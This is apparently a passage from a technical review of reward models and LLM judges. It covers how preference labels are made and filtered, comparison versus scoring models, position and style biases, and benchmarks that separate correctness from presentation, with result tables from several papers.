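People made the verified labels, so the comparison may favour people. The same team says that language models were more reliable than its annotators on mathematics and code. Its models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones should do better on anything with a definite answer. But different models showed strong biases of their own, and a single model applies its biases to millions of pairs with no other annotator to outvote it.

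Marking the stronger model's answer as chosen produces preference labels without a judge. Suppose the strong model is right 80% of the time and the weak one 50%, independently. In half of the pairs, exactly one answer is right, and a fifth of those pairs are labelled backwards. In the other half, both answers are right or both are wrong, so the label doesn't reflect a difference in correctness. The strong model's style predicts the label in every pair, so a reward model that learned to recognise that style would match all the labels without checking whether the answers are right.

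Where a known answer exists, developers can avoid most of this by using a checker. They sample several answers to a problem, run the checker, and pair a right answer with a wrong one. The label is only as reliable as the check. If the checker compares only final answers, a solution with two errors that cancel out can become the chosen answer. Weak tests also let wrong programs pass, which Wen and colleagues demonstrated deliberately with two easy tests. Passing those two tests correlated more strongly with human verdicts (0.59) than passing the full set of about 34 did (0.49). When they trained on the full set instead, correctness improved and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often.

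Even with perfect labels, the developer still has to balance the pairs for length and other surface features.

### Filtering 40 million pairs down to 26 million

The most detailed public test of label quality is the pipeline behind Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of open scoring models that led the main benchmarks on release. Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% contained text written by language models. The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds:

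1. Language models describe each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what the user would want, and how to judge it.
2. Human annotators verify a small set of pairs with the help of these notes. They must look up facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they make the final decision.
3. The team trains a Bradley–Terry scoring model on pairs that language models have labelled, and tests it on the human-verified pairs.
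4. For each verified pair that the scoring model gets wrong, a search program fetches eight similar unverified pairs. It fetches fewer where the model was right, and fewest where it was also confident.
5. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples, and the team combines their votes. The next round starts again from step 3 with more data.

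The second stage used these results to check the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labelling. If the best scoring model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair was kept; otherwise, language models judged it again. The team also trained a second scoring model only on human-verified pairs and used it in a filter that kept a pair if this model agreed with its label and either the first scoring model or the language models did too. The process kept 26 million pairs and removed 14 million. Fewer than 500,000 pairs had gone through full human verification.

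In a spot check, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the two scoring models kept and 92% of those they reversed. Older reward models did considerably worse as filters.

The team tested the parts of the pipeline on an early version with 16 million pairs. These are average benchmark scores for the resulting reward models at the start and after eight rounds:

| Training pairs | Start | After eight rounds |
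|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a scoring model, no human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting model. With filtering, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on just 290,000 pairs (1.8% of the set) beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Scores kept rising as the team added more filtered pairs.

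A smaller experiment measured what the human work contributed. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had the notes from step 1, and 3.2 when they could also use search engines and other tools. In a separate one-round test, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, which could be noise. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving people the means to check an answer, since their unaided judgments helped little more than filtering by models.

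These comparisons cover only one pipeline, and mostly one round of it. The team could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models of the time at scale. The finding that purely automatic labelling fails may not hold for today's models.

### What a label can teach about correctness

A preference label records only which of two answers is better. It doesn't show where the rejected answer went wrong or whether the chosen answer is right. If both answers are wrong, training still raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's.

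A reward model trained on many labels can be more accurate than the labels themselves if their errors are random. Suppose annotators always recognise the correct answer, but a third of their labels get flipped by accident. The correct answer then wins two thirds of pairs whatever its length, and training gives the two-feature reward from the previous section the weights $w_c = \log 2 \approx 0.69$ and $w_l = 0$. The reward model picks the correct answer every time, although a third of its training labels were wrong. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found similar resilience in a real training run. With 33.6% of 300,000 labels changed by simulated noise, the scaling trend seen with clean labels persisted, though the researchers suspect that more data is needed to average out the noise.

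Methods for training on unreliable labels usually assume that every label has the same chance of being flipped. *ROPO* (2024) makes this assumption and calls it standard. In Hosking and colleagues' study, however, crowdworkers' chance of missing a mistake depended on how confident the answer sounded. When errors depend on tone or length, training the reward model on more labels from the same annotators only makes it learn their bias more precisely.

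## Models that read both answers together

A comparison model reads both answers in a single text, so it can compare two solutions at the exact point where they diverge. However, its preferences may not form a consistent ranking (it may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A), and they may depend on which answer comes first.

### Trained comparison models and prompted judges

Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-Blender*, built an early comparison model, PairRanker (later papers call it PairRM), to choose among answers from 11 open language models. They argued that answers from good models often differ by only a few words, and that even people struggle to grade such answers without a direct comparison. PairRanker works in three steps:

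1. A program joins the prompt and the two answers into one text, with a marker in front of each part.
2. A small transformer reads the whole text. Its representation of each word can draw on every other word, including those in the other answer.
3. The output layer gives each answer a score that is valid only within that pair. The difference between the two scores is the model's confidence that one answer is better.

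PairRanker's training labels came from automatic measures of how closely each answer resembled a reference answer, so a "better" answer was one more like the reference. To rank N answers, PairRanker reads every pair in both orders, and a program adds up its confidences. This takes N(N − 1) readings, or 110 for 11 answers. Keeping a current best answer and comparing it with each of the others in turn takes only N − 1 comparisons, but gave worse results.

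Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, turned an ordinary chat model into a comparison model. Their input labels the answers A and B, and they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to output the letter of the better one. If the model gives the two letters probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the predicted chance that the first answer is better is $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. They also trained a Bradley–Terry scoring model on the same base model and data. These are the pairwise accuracies on RewardBench, in per cent:

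| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, prompted to judge | 93.6 | 44.3 | 71.3 | 73.5 |
| Scoring model | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Comparison model | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 |

The first row is a generative judge in its simplest form, with no special training. Training on preference pairs helped in every category. Reading the answers together made a large difference only in reasoning, which covers mathematics and code.

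This may be because scoring models receive weak corrections when two answers have nearly identical hidden states, as Xie and colleagues described. A comparison model forms one hidden state after reading both answers, which can represent the difference between them directly. Dong and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they trained only one model of each kind on this data.

### Three answers that beat each other in a circle

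Suppose a judge prefers whichever answer wins on at least two of three qualities, and three answers to a prompt rank like this:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Suppose answer A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. To match all three preferences, a scoring model would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible. Any ranking gets at most two of the three pairs right, and if the training data contains all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the three scores are equal.

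A comparison model can represent this cycle because it judges each pair separately. But then there is no best answer to select. If a program compares two of the answers and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, proposed a design between the two kinds, the general preference model. It reads each answer separately, as a scoring model does, but outputs a list of numbers instead of one. With two numbers per answer, each answer is an arrow in a plane, and the log-odds that A beats B are

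$$s(A \succ B) = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1 = \lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert \sin\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the anticlockwise angle from A's arrow to B's. Three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, reproduce the cycle, with each answer beating the next 70% of the time. Exchanging A and B exactly reverses the sign of $s$, so the order of the answers cannot matter, and N answers need only N readings. However, no layer of the network ever processes the two answers together, so the model has no direct contrast to work with.

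On four datasets built to contain cycles, the general preference model reached 100% accuracy and a scoring model reached 50% to 63%. No set of scores can exceed 67% on a three-way cycle, though Zhang and colleagues compare the scoring model to random guessing. Gains on ordinary preferences depended on the base model. The RewardBench average rose from 74.9 to 82.3 with a 2-billion-parameter base (using the best of four list lengths) and from 90.6 to 91.9 with an 8-billion-parameter base. On the reasoning pairs, the larger scoring model did about as well as the best competing model, with 96.5 compared to 96.4.

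The design also cannot always represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. In the plane, no fourth arrow can beat all three arrows above, because those three don't fit into a half-circle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that longer lists help, but that for any fixed length the model still fails on some cycle. The paper adds an ordinary score to the cyclic term, which raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by about 1.2 points with a small base model.

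The ability to represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, helps little in judging correctness. A right answer beats a wrong one and two right answers tie, so a cycle among solutions to a maths problem must come from the judge's mistakes or from preferences about something other than correctness.

Such inconsistencies were fairly common in older judges. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from three models at a time and found inconsistent preferences on 4% to 8% of prompts with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and on 21% to 23% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict reduced position bias but made its preferences inconsistent more often.

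Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested six small recent models on school texts and student essays. Strict cycles made up 0.0% of triples for every model. Nearly all the inconsistencies involved ties: a model rated A and B as equal, and B and C as equal, but preferred A to C. A model could produce this pattern if it ranked the texts soundly but missed small differences.

### How the order of the answers changes the verdict

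*Position bias* is a change of verdict caused only by the order of the two answers. One source is the architecture. In a language model that reads from left to right, the representation of the second answer can depend on the first answer, but not vice versa. Jiang and colleagues and Dong and colleagues shuffled the order during training so that position would not predict the label. According to Zhang and colleagues, the outputs of such models are still highly asymmetric.

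To measure the bias, testers show the judge every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and count how often the preferred answer changes. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on correcting position bias, notes that the Bradley–Terry formula can take in display order as an extra term. Let $d$ be the log-odds that the judge would give answer A if order had no effect, and $b$ the bonus for coming first. Then

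$$\text{log-odds for A} = \begin{cases} d + b & \text{if A comes first,}\\ d - b & \text{if A comes second.}\end{cases}$$

The average of the two is $d$, and half their difference is $b$. If the judge always picks the answer with the better odds, its verdict flips exactly when $|d| < |b|$. A bias of constant strength therefore changes verdicts only on pairs that the judge scores as close.

Brocai and Becker's results fit this well. When GPT-5.4 mini chose the easier of two school texts, it gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the pairs that teachers had rated furthest apart, but for only 66% of the closest pairs. They conclude that a judge's overall flip rate is a poor guide to whether it can rank texts. Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, ranking accuracy correlated at 0.90 with consistency on the pairs rated furthest apart and at 0.56 (not statistically significant)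 with overall consistency.

Their argument is sound for ranking essays but less reassuring for judging correctness. A right solution and a copy with one wrong step may look almost equal to a judge, so the order in which they are presented can decide the verdict even though only one is right.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, audited eight judges from two model families on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges. Swapping the order of the answers flipped 32.0% of verdicts for the smallest judge, Qwen3 1.7B, and 11.7% to 14.7% for four releases from the stronger family, MiniMax. More accurate judges flipped less often (correlation −0.96), but newer releases did not always flip less than older ones. The newest MiniMax release flipped on 14.7% of pairs, the highest rate in its family, so it can have been right in both orders on at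 most 85% of pairs.

Another recent test, *LLMAdBench* (2026), used eight judges to compare answers that contained advertising. The table lists its average alongside figures from Yang and colleagues on LLMBar and from Brocai and Becker on school texts and essays.

| Judge | Material | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | LLMBar | 32.0% |
| MiniMax M2 to M2.7 | LLMBar | 11.7–14.7% |
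| GPT-5.4 mini | School texts | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Student essays | 27% |
| Gemma 3 4B | School texts | 78% |
| Eight judges, average | Answers with advertising | 31.4% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. For example, the judges in the advertising test could declare a tie, so a change from a tie to a preference also counted. But none of these judges has a rate of changed verdicts close to zero, and the rate depends on the material being judged as well as the model.

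The direction of the bias also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), a study of judges comparing summaries, order affected 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts. The bias favoured the second summary in 794 of them and the first in one, while the rest showed no clear pattern. Order affected 142 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdicts, and the bias was much less one-sided, favouring the second summary in 68 and the first in 38. GPT-5.4 mini's bias reversed direction between Brocai and Becker's two datasets. Among its inconsistent verdicts, it chose whichever text came first 97% of the time on school texts and 3% on essays. A correction fitted to one kind of text could therefore make verdicts on another kind worse.

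The safer remedy is to judge every pair in both orders. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in reinforcement learning for role-play. The training program splits the answers to a prompt into pairs and has a judge compare each pair twice, once in each order. An answer that wins both times gets a positive reward, and one that loses both times gets a negative one. If the two verdicts conflict, the pair counts as a tie, and the program drops both answers before computing the advantages. If every pair for a prompt is a tie, that prompt produces no update.

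For 16 answers this takes 16 judgements, compared with 240 for judging every pair in both orders. It keeps a judge's preference for the answer shown first or second from becoming a reward, but it discards close pairs. With a judge as indecisive as Gemma 3 4B on school texts, it would discard nearly four fifths of the pairs.

Asking the same judge again in the same order helps much less, because its errors repeat. When Yang and colleagues took a majority vote over five samples from Qwen3 1.7B, accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Having two judges debate shifted verdicts far more, moving them 32 points towards the right answer in one pairing. But the software counted any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A and didn't record how often that happened, so the effect's true size is unknown.

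A judge can also be consistent and still wrong. One that always picked the longer answer would give the same verdict whichever answer came first. Yang and colleagues tested for this length bias separately by padding answers with harmless filler, and measured a bias of 0.547 for Qwen3 1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

Scoring models rate each answer separately, so there is no order of answers to swap, but the order within an answer can affect them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) moved the correct option around within lists of choices and found significant position effects in all five scoring models they tested, with deviations of 2% to 28%.

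### PairJudge RM and its knockout tournament

In *PairJudge RM*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), who also created RM-Bench, built a comparison model for mathematics that judges whether each solution is correct instead of which one is better. In one of their examples, the problem is to find the perimeter of a regular hexagon made of six equilateral triangles, each with a perimeter of 21 inches. The first solution calculates that each side is 7 inches and gets 42 inches. The second multiplies 21 by 6 and gets 126, which wrongly includes the edges inside the hexagon.

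PairJudge RM reads the problem and both solutions, writes out a check of every step, and then labels each solution "correct" or "incorrect". It can therefore reject both solutions, unlike a model that must pick a winner. The prompt also includes a reminder that two solutions with different final answers can't both be right.

The researchers made the training data as follows:

1. They filtered a collection of 860,000 maths problems down to 426,000, removing proofs, multiple-choice questions and problems with unclear answers.
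2. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 24 solutions to each problem.
3. Where some solutions were right and others wrong, Gemini 1.5 Flash judged them in pairs, making 2.2 million comparisons in all.
4. The researchers kept the 1.3 million comparisons in which both labels were right, then removed those that strayed from the required format. That left 432,000.
5. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B Instruct to reproduce these written judgements.

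Gemini labelled both solutions correctly in only 59% of its comparisons, so the filter in step 4 removed many judgements. The filter checked only the labels, so it could keep a judgement that reached the right labels through faulty reasoning.

A program chooses among many solutions by running a knockout tournament. It groups the solutions by final answer and pairs solutions from different groups. A solution labelled correct eliminates one labelled incorrect. If both are labelled correct, one advances at random, and if both are labelled incorrect, both are eliminated. The tournament ends when one solution is left or all the remaining solutions share a final answer. Every match removes at least one solution, so 64 solutions need at most 63 matches, while comparing all pairs would take 2,016.

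A knockout tournament needs fewer comparisons, but a single error can eliminate a correct solution. If only one of 64 solutions is right, it may have to survive six rounds. With a judge that handles each match correctly 90% of the time, it would have a 53% chance of surviving all six. A right answer that many solutions share is much safer, since one wrong verdict removes only one of them. Liu and colleagues didn't report how often the labels change when the order of the two solutions is swapped.

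The tests used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, with solutions from three policy models. The first three columns of results show the percentage of problems solved when choosing among 64 solutions, and the last column shows the average for 16, 32 and 64 solutions. The row for other reward models shows the highest score among eight such models in each column.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B | Average |
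|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 42.0 | 73.6 | 59.2 | 58.3 |
| Best other reward model | 56.2 | 78.0 | 67.6 | 66.3 |
| Majority voting | 58.8 | 78.0 | 73.6 | 69.4 |
| PairJudge RM | 65.6 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 73.0 |

Majority voting, which takes the most common final answer, had a higher average score than each of the eight other reward models, whose averages ranged from 62.4 to 66.3. On the harder Olympiad Bench, PairJudge RM's lead over voting shrank to about a point (33.9 against 32.8), and voting scored higher in two of the nine comparisons.

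The models all date from 2024 or earlier and are small or old by current standards, so the gaps between methods are more informative than the scores.

The gains on MATH-500 came mostly from problems of medium difficulty. Liu and colleagues sorted the problems into quarters by the share of each problem's 64 solutions that were wrong, and compared PairJudge RM with two of the other reward models. The comparison here is with the better of those two in each quarter.

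| Problems | Llama 8B, other | Llama 8B, PairJudge RM | Llama 70B, other | Llama 70B, PairJudge RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Second quarter | 80% | 91% | 94% | 98% |
| Third quarter | 43% | 62% | 62% | 89% |
| Hardest quarter | 6% | 10% | 14% | 22% |

Almost any choice is right in the easiest quarter of problems. In the hardest quarter, right solutions are rare, and sometimes the policy model wrote none for a selection method to find.

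The evidence that these gains come from reading two solutions together is weak. The reward model with the lowest MATH-500 average, at 62.4, also read both solutions. It was a comparison model of the kind that Dong and colleagues trained to output a letter, and it did worse than the models that read one solution at a time. Unlike that model, PairJudge RM writes out its checks, learned from correctness labels, and uses a tournament that benefits from answers that many solutions share.

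Liu and colleagues ran a closer test by training a new version of PairJudge RM and a critic model on the same problems with the same computing budget. The critic also wrote out its checks but read one solution at a time. PairJudge RM judged correctness more accurately, averaging 67.3% against the critic's 62.3%. But every pair in the test had two different final answers, so at least one had to be wrong, and only PairJudge RM could use that information because it read both solutions.

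The gap shrank to three problems in 500 when the methods chose among 64 solutions from Qwen2.5 7B. PairJudge RM solved 79.2% of problems, and a majority vote over the solutions that the critic didn't reject solved 78.6%. Qwen already solved most of these problems unaided, which limited how much either method could outperform the other. Still, most of PairJudge RM's advantage over ordinary reward models probably comes from checking the work and pooling repeated answers, and only a small part from comparing solutions side by side.

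## Tests that separate correctness from presentation

If the right answers in a test share a surface feature that the wrong ones lack, a reward model can score well without judging correctness. The most widely used test of 2024 had this flaw in its mathematics pairs. Several groups have since built tests that hold presentation fixed or vary it on purpose.

### When the writer gives the answer away

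Researchers used to test reward models on pairs held out from preference datasets, where accuracy stalls at 60% to 70% because annotators disagree about the labels. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built *RewardBench* to use pairs with a definite reason to prefer one answer, such as a bug or a false statement in the other. Its reasoning category has 984 pairs of programs and 447 pairs of solutions to maths problems.

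In each maths pair, a person wrote the right solution and a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through RLHF wrote the wrong one. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that the human solutions, which often skip steps, averaged 219 tokens (words or word pieces), while machine-written ones averaged 407. A reward model could therefore get most pairs right by recognising whether a person or a machine wrote each solution.

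The scores suggest that many reward models relied on differences in how the solutions were written. Math-Shepherd, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, got 94.4% of the maths pairs right, while GPT-4o, which was far better at solving such problems, got 72.5% when prompted to judge. A simple preference for long answers can't explain this, because the right solution was usually the shorter one and that preference would have lowered the scores. The models must have picked up on some other difference between the two kinds of writing.

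Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, built RewardMATH to remove writing style as a cue to correctness. GPT-4 rewrote each human solution in the step-by-step style of a language model, and the rewritten solution is compared with nine wrong ones. The wrong solutions come from a pool of 14 language models, according to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025). A reward model gets credit for a problem only if it scores the right solution above all nine wrong ones, so random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

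*AceMath* (2024), a paper on language models for mathematics, lists results on both tests, in per cent:

| Reward model | RewardBench maths | RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to judge | 72.5 | 26.0 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 98.7 | 20.5 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 96.9 | 22.2 |
| InternLM2 7B | 94.9 | 37.3 |
| Skywork-o1 PRM 7B | 78.5 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM 72B | 96.0 | 68.5 |
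| AceMath 72B | 97.1 | 68.9 |

Most reward models scored around 30% or lower on RewardMATH. Some of the drop comes from the format, since beating nine wrong solutions is harder than beating one, but by a rough calculation the format explains only a small part. If the scores of right and wrong solutions follow bell curves with the same spread, a model that wins 96.9% of pairs should pick the right solution out of ten about 84% of the time. Skywork-Reward did so 22% of the time, which corresponds to winning only about 66% of pairs.

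GPT-4o's low figure needs to be read differently because *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that most prompted language models gave every solution the same score, and a tie counts as a failure. Their ratings were too coarse for this test, but they might still have distinguished the solutions in a direct comparison.

The last three models in the table specialise in mathematics. Skywork-o1 PRM scores each step of a solution, and *AceMath* suggests that it did badly on RewardBench because the human-written solutions leave steps out. *AceMath* trained its own reward models on solutions from many language models, which a program labelled by comparing final answers. Scoring models can do much better than 30% on this test, though even the best failed on almost a third of the problems.

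### One writer, three styles

RewardMATH removes one difference in style. RM-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, also measures how much style matters. For its maths and code prompts, GPT-4o wrote several answers, and the researchers used known solutions and unit tests to pick one right and one wrong. For chat, they prompted GPT-4o to insert a factual error into a correct answer, and people checked both versions. GPT-4o wrote both answers in these pairs, but an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful replies to the safety prompts.

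GPT-4o then wrote each answer in three styles: a concise summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. In maths, the right solutions average 319, 500 and 720 tokens in these styles and the wrong ones 321, 504 and 720, so length does not indicate correctness when the style is the same. The lengths match less closely in chat, where the wrong plain-text answers are about 16% longer than the right ones.

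Each right version meets each wrong version, which gives nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right, with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

*Easy accuracy* is the average over the three cells where the right answer has the more elaborate style, *normal accuracy* over those where the styles match, and *hard accuracy* over those where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A model that ignored style would score the same on all three, while one that always picked the more elaborate answer, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100% on easy, 50% on normal and 0% on hard.

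Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The table gives results for the top-ranked model, Skywork-Reward 8B, and for two models that behaved very differently in maths.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B, all subjects | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B, maths | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 | 60.6 |
| InternLM2 20B, maths | 64.9 | 68.2 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
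| Tulu 2.5 13B trained on Nectar, maths | 32.1 | 47.8 | 63.6 | 47.9 |

The leader's score of 95.7% on safety, where refusals and harmful replies are easy to tell apart, raised its overall average considerably. In maths, the leader preferred the wrong solution more than 70% of the time when that solution had the more elaborate style, and in code its hard accuracy was only 30.7%. Converting the three maths figures to log-odds, as in the two-feature example, gives a weight of about 1.4 for the more elaborate style and about 0.6 for correctness. These estimates are rough because they combine problems of very different difficulty, but style clearly counted for more than correctness.

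InternLM2 20B was an exception, as its maths accuracy hardly changed with style. The 7B version was similarly steady on hard pairs and had the highest RewardMATH score among the general-purpose models in the earlier table. Two tests built in different ways therefore gave consistent results for this family. In chat, however, InternLM2 20B had an accuracy of 92% on easy pairs and 24% on hard pairs, so style can affect a model's judgements much more in one subject than in another.

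A reward model can score well on hard accuracy by preferring plainer answers, so the three figures have to be read together. The Tulu model's hard accuracy in maths was 63.6%, more than twice the leader's, but the model preferred the plainer answer in most comparisons and did slightly worse than guessing when the styles matched.

Scoring correctness and verbosity separately did not fully solve the problem in Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a large reward model from NVIDIA. Liu and colleagues plotted its two scores for the concise and detailed answers and found that the correctness score separated right answers from wrong ones only in safety. In maths and code, the right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

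RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown, so it doesn't measure other preferences that Liu and colleagues noticed, such as one model's preference for code with no explanation. The nine comparisons for each prompt also use restyled versions of just one right answer and one wrong answer, so a reward model that fails to detect the error in the wrong answer may get several comparisons wrong. In their 2025 paper, Kim and colleagues found that wrong solutions drawn from a range of models were nearly five times as varied as restyled versions of one wrong solution.

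### Harder questions and more wrong answers

JudgeBench, another test from 2024, uses harder questions and doesn't vary the style. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), it has 350 pairs of answers written by GPT-4o and 270 written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. One answer in each pair is right and the other wrong. Because the same model wrote both, a reward model can't choose between them by which model wrote them, but the wrong answer can still be longer or better organised. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and the best reward models of the time scored only about 64%.

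Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), also from 2024, tests human preference and correctness separately. Its human-preference part uses the choices of Chatbot Arena users. Its correctness part takes five existing benchmarks (GPQA for science, MMLU for general knowledge, MATH, MBPP for programming, and IFEval for following instructions) and sets language models' right answers against their wrong ones. One of the scoring models that Malik and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 88.6% on RewardBench, 71.2% on RM-Bench and 63.7% on PPE's correctness part.

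The tests agree more closely on which models are good. Across 17 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between PPE correctness and RM-Bench. They had deliberately trained three of the 17 on reversed labels, which inflates the correlation because any test can separate a broken model from a working one. Among the rest, two models scored 68.5 and 49.8 on RewardBench 2, a gap of nearly 19 points, but were only 3 points apart on RM-Bench. Even PPE's correctness and human-preference scores correlated at 0.93 across the 17, so comparing them shows less than one might expect about what the correctness scores add.

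Malik and colleagues also fault PPE, RewardBench and RM-Bench for reusing questions from public benchmarks, which may appear in the training data of a reward model or of the language model it is built on. For RewardBench 2, they took about 70% of the 1,865 prompts from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots. Except in a category for questions with several equally good answers, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%.

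Getting reliable labels for 183 maths questions took several steps:

1. A group of language models answered each question five times per model, and the most common final answer became the provisional solution.
2. Another language model marked which answers matched it, because programs that look for an exact match stumble over rounding, units and long answers.
3. The researchers chose one right answer and three wrong ones.
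4. They checked every question by hand, because even the strongest language models are unreliable at maths.

These are some of the results, in per cent. "Instructions" refers to constraints that a program can check, such as avoiding a given letter. In "focus", the wrong answers respond to a slightly different question.

| Reward model | Maths | Instructions | Factuality | Focus | Average, all six categories |
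|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, generative judge | 89.8 | 61.9 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, generative judge | 85.2 | 57.5 | 67.4 | 84.1 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 4, generative judge | 74.9 | 41.9 | 82.7 | 86.2 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, scoring model | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.6 | 98.4 | 84.1 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B, scoring model | 62.8 | 42.5 | 69.9 | 96.2 | 73.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the best scoring model by 12 points in maths, or about 22 questions, which is too many to put down to luck. This gap is not visible in the average because the scoring model won in most of the other categories. Not every judge that writes its verdict in words won in maths, as Claude Opus 4 did slightly worse than Skywork-Reward-V2. The reporting method also favoured the judges somewhat, because the researchers tried two prompts, one showing all four answers together and one asking for separate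 ratings, and reported the better result for each judge.

While building the factuality questions, Malik and colleagues found that a language model's natural mistakes were harder for reward models to catch than subtle errors it was instructed to make. RM-Bench's chat pairs contain only deliberate errors, so a good score on them may overstate how well a reward model would catch an ordinary hallucination.

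### How much of the recent gain is judgement

Scores on these tests have risen quickly. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report 96.0% on RM-Bench and 83.4% on JudgeBench for the strongest version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which has 8 billion parameters. *Skill-RM* (2026), which introduces a generative judge that follows written evaluation procedures, gives more recent comparisons. It reports results for the standard versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, which score slightly lower.

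| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM 70B, scoring model | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (Qwen3), scoring model | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (Llama 3.1), scoring model | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| RM-R1 32B, generative judge | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 |
| Skill-RM 27B, generative judge | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| Skill-RM 122B, generative judge | 82.9 | 84.2 | 85.2 |

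A small scoring model from 2025 was still close to the top in mid-2026. The difference between 82.1% and 85.2% on JudgeBench would be only 11 of 350 pairs, so the order of the leading models there is not settled.

The newer model's RM-Bench result must partly reflect better judgement of correctness, at least for answers like those in the benchmark, and not only training that removed the particular biases RM-Bench measures. Its 96.0% average is the mean of easy, normal and hard accuracy, and none of these can exceed 100%, so it must have scored at least 88% on each. The 2024 leader scored 46.6% on hard pairs, so most of the style bias has gone. But the 2024 leader also scored only 74.7% on normal pairs, where both answers have the same style. Removing a style bias should change little on those pairs, as was the case with Hong and colleagues' penalty, so reaching 88% there also required getting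 better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

It's less clear how far this carries over to other material. The original Skywork-Reward and the standard V2 can be compared fairly because both are built on Llama 3.1 8B. On RM-Bench, V2 closed 76% of the gap between its predecessor's score and a perfect one. On RewardBench 2, it closed 41% of the gap overall and 40% in the maths category. The rise on JudgeBench was similar, from about 64% for the leading models to 80%. These tests differ in difficulty, so the percentages are only a rough guide, but they suggest that roughly half of the improvement on RM-Bench is specific to that kind of test. The rest carries over to mostly new prompts and to harder questions, and looks like a real improvement in judgement.

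RM-Bench alone is not enough to judge a reward model. RM-R1 scored higher on it than the Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2, but scored only 6 points above random guessing on JudgeBench. The larger Skill-RM model had the best JudgeBench score in the table, but scored 7 points below its smaller version on RM-Bench.

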